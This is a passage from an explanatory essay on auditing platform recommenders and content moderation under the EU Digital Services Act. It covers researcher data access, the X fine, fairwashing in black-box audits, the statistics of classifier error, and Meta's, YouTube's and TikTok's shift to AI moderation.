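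Unlike most researchers, an auditor can look inside the company. But the audit assesses compliance with the law, and some of the duties concerning recommenders are easy to meet, such as describing the main factors in the ranking and offering a feed that isn't personalised. An auditor can give a positive opinion on both without learning whether the usual feed harms anyone. Under Article 35, on reducing risks, the auditor has to do more and test whether a safeguard such as TikTok's dispersion works, instead of accepting the company's account of it.

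Under Article 40, researchers can get access to platform data by two routes. Researchers who meet certain conditions can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts. For other data, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and sends the request to the platform. A delegated act with detailed rules for this second route took effect on 29 October 2025.

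The data researchers can request under the delegated act include records of what a platform recommended to individuals and the results of its tests of new features. Those would help most with attribution, as Facebook's tests of reshares helped its staff. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data, or if providing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

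### The fine on X

Researchers have had trouble getting even public data, which is the easier route. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to such data (European Commission, *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). This was the first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026).

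The Commission found that researchers could no longer collect the data independently and that X's procedure for granting access hindered them. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that this had undermined research into several systemic risks in the EU. X had 90 working days, or until about April 2026, to address the problem.

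The other two breaches concerned the blue checkmark, which users could buy although it suggested that X had verified them, and the public archive of advertisements, which was incomplete and unreliable. None of the three breaches involved the ranking itself. The fine was lower than expected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025).

A company might prefer a fine of this size to the discovery of a serious fault in its feed. But access to data can help outsiders detect such a fault before anyone has enough evidence to accuse the platform of causing harm. X published its new ranking code the month after the fine, but this didn't replace the missing data because the code doesn't show which posts people saw.

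### A compliant system or a compliant front

Even when a company provides access, outsiders need to know whether the data match what users get. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor cannot establish this through a single interface run by the company. They call it fairwashing when a company shows the auditor a compliant model but gives its users a different one.

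The proof assumes the company knows the auditor's questions and the standard it has to meet. If its real system meets the standard, the company can answer truthfully. If not, it looks for a set of answers that would pass. If no such set exists, every company would fail, so the test is useless. Otherwise, the company sends those answers, and the auditor receives exactly what an honest company with a compliant system might have sent. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the company can answer them the same way.

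Suppose the standard is that a system must accept women at least 80% as often as men. The real system accepts 40 of every 100 men and 10 of every 100 women, a ratio of 25%. To pass, the company needs to report 32 accepted women, so it changes 22 of the 90 rejections to acceptances and alters nothing else. (The paper has a general formula for the share of answers a company must alter, but it gives a negative number for any realistic threshold, so it can't be right as printed.)

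When a regulator asks what a recommender would show a 15-year-old, a platform could answer using a cautious model while running its usual one on teenagers' phones. Volkswagen used a similar trick with diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recall that during the 2024 European elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official API and what its public site showed. An ordinary fault, rather than deception, could have caused these discrepancies. The researchers could only notice them because they had a second source to compare with the API.

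### Checking one source against another

The remedy is to compare the company's answers with a source it doesn't control. An auditor could use test accounts to see what the public site shows, as long as the company can't recognise those accounts and treat them differently. If the two sources should match exactly, a single mismatch shows that something is wrong.

Usually the records are harder to match. In a test of hiring software, for instance, the official interface might record each applicant's sex, while the public form has only names. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues guess the sex from the last letter of the first name, which is right 94.2% of the time for French names. The auditor then has to work out whether a mismatch comes from a wrong guess or an altered answer.

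Let p be the accuracy of the matching, here 0.942, and γ the share of answers the company has altered. A check produces a mismatch with probability

γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

because either the matching works and exposes an altered answer, or it fails on an honest one. If the company is honest, γ is zero and the probability is 5.8%. If it alters 10% of its answers, the probability is 14.6%.

Suppose the auditor makes 127 checks and wants at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest company. An honest company produces about seven mismatches on average, but sometimes more by chance. Under the binomial distribution, it has a 6.6% chance of producing 12 or more and a 3.3% chance of producing 13 or more. The auditor should therefore accuse the company only if there are at least 13 mismatches.

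| Share of answers altered | Average mismatches in 127 checks | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.3% |
| 3% | 10.7 | 28% |
| 10% | 18.6 | 94% |

With 127 checks, an auditor is very likely to catch a company that alters 10% of its answers, but will usually miss one that alters 3%. The auditor can improve the odds with more checks or better matching.

The auditor must also measure the matching's accuracy without the company's help. If the company persuades the auditor that the matching is right only 85.4% of the time, the auditor will expect about 19 mismatches from an honest company, the same number that altering 10% of the answers produces. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that can influence the auditor's estimate of this accuracy can always hide its alterations, however many checks the auditor makes.

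The test of the method used a standard dataset of census records, not a live feed. It simulated both the company and the auditor, with a simple model trained to predict who earned more than $50,000. The model originally predicted a high income for women only 24% as often as for men. The simulated company passed the 80% test by altering 32% of the women's negative results. With 127 checks, the auditor caught this 70% of the time.

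The 94% chance of detection in the table applies when the company spreads its alterations evenly over everything the auditor checks. A company that chose its alterations carefully would be harder to catch. The chance fell to 37% when the company altered only the records of the women who were already closest to a positive result, because it then needed fewer changes.

### Why a feed is harder to check

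Unlike a person's recorded income, a feed changes between two queries, and even identical TikTok accounts get very different videos. An auditor who compared individual videos would find mismatches almost everywhere, even if all of TikTok's answers were honest.

It would make more sense to compare totals. Suppose a platform's interface shows that weight-loss videos make up 5% of what it recommends to 15-year-olds, but the figure is 12% in recordings from 300 teenagers' phones. That gap deserves an explanation, although the teenagers who volunteered may be unusual. The recordings would have to be of the screen, because if the teenagers instead donated data files downloaded from the platform, both figures would again come from the company.

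On X, an auditor could ideally run the published ranker on the posts a user was shown and compare the order. This would require the trained parameters, which X hasn't published, along with the user's history and the settings in force at the time. X could keep the parameters secret and still allow a check by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Such a proof could show that a particular feed came from a particular model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulation doesn't currently support this approach.

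## Moderation by machine at YouTube and Meta

Outsiders can check some of a platform's evidence, but the platform is better placed to notice harm because it holds every post and a record of every view. Software already does most of the search for harm. In 2020, after the pandemic sent many of its reviewers home, YouTube came close to testing whether software could do the job alone.

### YouTube with fewer reviewers

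Normally, YouTube's software flags videos that may break the rules, and human reviewers decide what to do with them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the reviewers find every quarter that millions of flagged videos break no rules. When Covid-19 left far fewer reviewers available, YouTube let the software remove many videos that nobody had checked, knowing that some would be harmless. Removing only what the remaining staff had time to check would have left more harmful videos online.

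| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | A later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 9.5 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 | 482,453 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 | 72,301 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% | 15% |

The removal figures for 2020 come from Tubefilter (2020), and the exact appeal numbers come from the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown*. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million removals for the first quarter instead of 6.1 million.

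The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of those removed, but this isn't the error rate, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. If the other removals had been mistaken as often as the appealed ones, more than five million would have been wrong. The true number was probably much lower, since people whose videos clearly broke the rules had less reason to appeal. But some owners of harmless videos probably didn't appeal either, since three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer.

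The jump in successful appeals can't be attributed to the loss of reviewers alone, because YouTube also made its software stricter. It knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals for extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. To limit the damage, YouTube mostly did not issue strikes, which can lead to a channel being terminated, for videos that no person had reviewed.

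In September 2020, Tubefilter reported that YouTube was bringing back more human moderators. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, had told the Financial Times that machines couldn't be as precise as people. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, creators appealed more often in the later quarter but succeeded less often. This suggests fewer mistaken removals, although YouTube's rules and the kinds of people who appealed may also have changed.

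Appeals can't reveal how many harmful videos the software missed, because nobody appeals when a harmful video stays online.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose people publish 100 million posts, and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, break a rule. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 90,000 posts correctly and 999,000 wrongly, so only about 8% of its flags are right. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Harmless posts are so much more common than harmful ones that even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

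In general, the share of flags that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of posts that break the rule, r is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless posts that it flags. Catching every harmful post would raise the result only from 8% to 9%. To make half of the flags right, engineers would have to cut false alarms from 1% of harmless posts to 0.09%.

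Platforms could reduce wrong flags by flagging only the posts that the classifier scores highest. Suppose the classifier then catches 50% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless ones. It makes 50,000 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones, so 83% of its flags are right, but it misses 50,000 harmful posts instead of 10,000. YouTube did the opposite in 2020, accepting more mistakes in order to remove more harmful videos.

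Having people check the flags avoids much of this trade-off. If reviewers check all 1,089,000 posts flagged by the original classifier and judge 95% of the harmful ones and 95% of the harmless ones correctly, they remove 85,500 harmful posts and 49,950 harmless ones. About 63% of removals are then right, compared with 8% if the company had removed everything the classifier flagged. Different software could also do this second check if it didn't repeat the classifier's mistakes, but a copy of the same classifier would approve all 999,000 wrong flags.

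A correct flag is also useless if the ranking ignores it, as happened during Facebook's ranking fault of 2021–22.

### Measuring what the classifier misses

The 10,000 harmful posts that the original classifier misses aren't on any list of flags. To estimate how many views such posts get, the company can use the random samples that measure prevalence, as long as people label everything in them, flagged or not. The number of labelled views it needs is roughly

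n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the prevalence, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. To estimate a prevalence of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points, the company needs about 192,000 labelled views. Labelling them at 30 seconds each takes 1,600 hours, or a week's work for 40 people.

About 96 of those views would be harmful. If the classifier had flagged 70 of them, the company could estimate that the classifier misses 27% of harmful views, give or take nine points. A large platform can easily do this once, but a separate estimate for each of 80 languages would take more than 15 million labels, or a week's work for 3,200 people.

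The base-rate problem affects the labellers too. If they wrongly mark one harmless view in 1,000 as harmful, they add about 192 false cases to the 96 real ones, and the prevalence looks three times as high as it is. Someone else should therefore check every view that a labeller marks as harmful.

YouTube publishes its violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. TechRadar's *YouTube releases data on removal of rules-breaking videos* reported that the rate had fallen 70% since 2017, but pointed out that it covers only what the rules prohibit. YouTube can therefore change the figure by changing the rules. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, the rate rose slightly in early 2025 because YouTube had tightened its policy on online gambling. Bugs in Google's reporting system have also caused errors, and in May 2024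 the company corrected the number of videos reinstated in one quarter of 2023 from 31,183 to 26,483.

### When the grader makes the same mistakes

A company could save money by having software label the sample. But if it used the same classifier it was testing, it would conclude that the classifier missed nothing. YouTube's 70% figure for borderline videos may have the same weakness.

Grading a classifier with a different but similar model can also be misleading. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 harmful posts and the classifier catches 800. Of the 200 it misses, 150 use new slang. If the company grades it with a similar model that misses only those same 150 posts, it will estimate that the classifier catches 94% of harmful posts (800 of 850). If it instead uses people who also miss 150 posts, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, its estimate will be close to the true rate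 of 80%.

| | Similar model | Independent people |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts the grader finds | 850 | 850 |
| Number of these the classifier had flagged | 800 | 680 |
| Classifier's apparent catch rate | 94% | 80% |

Both graders are equally accurate, but only the people give the right catch rate. The company can also use their results to estimate the total number of harmful posts. If neither side flags harmless posts, it can multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap, which gives 800 × 850 / 680 = 1,000. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by catching some twice. With the similar model, the calculation gives only 850, because it misses the 150 posts in new slang.

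Slang changes partly because people want to avoid detection. TikTok moderators say AI struggles with emoji combinations that users adopt for this purpose, according to Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare*. Two models trained on the same older posts are likely to miss the same new combinations.

Flag counts can also distort comparisons between languages. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of Meta's effects in Israel and Palestine by the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. The review found that Meta proactively detected potential violations at much higher rates in Arabic than in Hebrew, probably because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Anyone comparing the number of flags might have concluded that Arabic speakers were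 more hostile. Having speakers of each language label random samples would have tested this.

People don't always provide an independent check. Kennedy and colleagues cite research in which people overseeing automated decisions did so correctly only about half the time, mainly because they put their organisation's goals first. Labellers may also copy the software's decision if they can see it, so the company should hide it from them.

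YouTube also trains its software on human reviewers' decisions. If it used the software's own decisions instead, the next version would learn the previous version's mistakes, much like a recommender that retrains on clicks it has influenced.

### Meta and TikTok cut their human teams

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years. It promised to deploy the new systems only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and to rely less on outside contractors, as Social Media Today's *Meta replaces moderation staff with AI, expands access to AI support bot* reported.

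By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta aims to move more than 90% of the review workload to AI by the end of the year, but only for certain formats. Hutchinson's headline therefore overstates the plan. People would still design, train and evaluate the systems, and decide critical cases such as appeals against disabled accounts, according to Mediafax's *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram*.

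TikTok also laid off trust and safety staff in several countries in July 2026, including about 300 people in Dublin. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (Lo) notes that the company did not attribute the cuts to AI moderation, though it mentioned "the latest technological innovations". By November, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) had reported a shift to AI-first moderation and a challenge by dismissed workers. According to Capital, TikTok assigns videos to moderators by language, not by region, so cuts in Ireland can affect users anywhere.

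TikTok says that automated systems made 97% of its removals between January and April 2026. That figure doesn't measure how well the software works. It would rise to 100% if TikTok dismissed all its moderators, even if the software found no more harmful videos than before.

In May 2025, journalists reported that Meta was also automating the reviews in which staff looked for risks in new products and features before launch. Because a feature that hasn't launched has no views to sample, Meta could instead have people review a random sample of the changes that software had approved, without telling them the software's decision, and then follow those changes after launch. A mistake in such a review can do more damage than missing a harmful post, because a change to the feed may affect every user.

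### The case for AI moderators

No company could hire enough people to watch everything users upload. In the spring of 2020, YouTube removed 10.8 million videos that its software detected first and about 382,000 that ordinary users detected first. Users had flagged more than 15.5 million videos, but YouTube removed only a small percentage of them, so human flags can be mostly wrong too.

Software can also act before many people have seen a video, but this advantage doesn't require removing the reviewers. In the last quarter of 2019, when YouTube still had its usual staff, almost 65% of the videos it removed had no views.

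The strongest argument for moderation by machine is that it can protect human reviewers. In *Meta*, an article in HuffPost Greece, Ζώταλη (2026) writes that former contract moderators for Meta in Kenya reported post-traumatic stress disorder from work that paid as little as $1.50 an hour. If software can recognise a video of a killing, a company has a good reason not to make someone watch it. Meta named repetitive reviews of graphic content as work to hand over to AI.

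This argument applies much less to the random samples that measure prevalence. In the example above, someone checking the classifier's flags would find about one harmful post in every 12, while someone labelling random views would find one in every 2,000. A company can therefore spare its reviewers most of the traumatic work and still keep enough reviewers to find out what its software misses.

AI may also help people whose languages platforms have neglected. Mediafax reports Meta's claim that its systems can understand 98% of the languages used online, whereas they previously covered about 80 languages. Even a mediocre system may be an improvement for a language that had no moderation before. But a system that understands a language may still miss its insults, and the claim includes no error rates.

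*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement from Meta that its newer systems, when tested, made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. If these figures are right, keeping the old process would mean more posts wrongly removed and more harmful ones left online.

Employees gave The Guardian a very different account in November 2026, describing "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, and software that removed legitimate posts because it missed nuance, especially outside English. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also cites the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is about six times the earlier rate, but the group may have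 received more reports as it became better known, and the count alone doesn't show how many takedowns were mistakes.

Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose mistakes are equally common in every language at first, and AI then reduces them by 20% in the languages used for 90% of posts but increases them by 50% in the languages used for the other 10%. Total mistakes would then be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 of what they were, a fall of 13%. Meta could test this by publishing its results for each language.

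Meta also didn't say in its statement who decided which answers were correct. If skilled people labelled the test posts without seeing the software's decisions, the comparison is fair. If another language model supplied the answers, shared errors could make the new systems look better than they are. Meta's promise to replace people only when AI does better depends on this test being sound.

### Harmful sequences of acceptable videos

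All these calculations assume that harm comes from individual posts. A video of a killing is harmful however someone comes across it, but the European Commission accused TikTok of harming people through long runs of similar videos that each complied with the rules. Knott and colleagues make a related distinction between harmful "destinations" and the "pathways" that lead to them, and propose separate measures for each. In TikTok's case, the pathway may do harm even if it never leads to a prohibited video.

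Suppose a classifier scores each video from 0 to 1 for promoting eating disorders, and the platform removes anything above 0.8. A teenager watches 300 videos of diets, workouts and low-calorie recipes, which score 0.1 each. The classifier flags none of them, which is correct because each video is harmless to most viewers. Lowering the limit below 0.1 would remove ordinary recipes from everyone's feed without identifying the problem with hers, which is the concentration of such videos.

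Software can count how often a subject appears in a session, and engineers could train a classifier on whole sessions, but they would need labelled sessions to do so. A session of 100 15-second videos lasts 25 minutes, so labelling 192,000 sessions would take 80,000 hours, fifty times as long as labelling the same number of single views.

The labellers would also lack information about the viewer. A hundred low-calorie recipes may help someone with diabetes and harm someone with anorexia, and the videos would look the same in both cases. To find out whether repetitive feeds cause harm, the company would have to randomly assign viewers to more or less repetitive feeds and ask about their health over several weeks. Software could run most of this study, but the evidence of harm would still come from the viewers' answers.

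Human moderators also usually judge posts one at a time, so replacing them with AI doesn't create this gap. Outside audits by AI agents can at least record whole sequences of recommendations.
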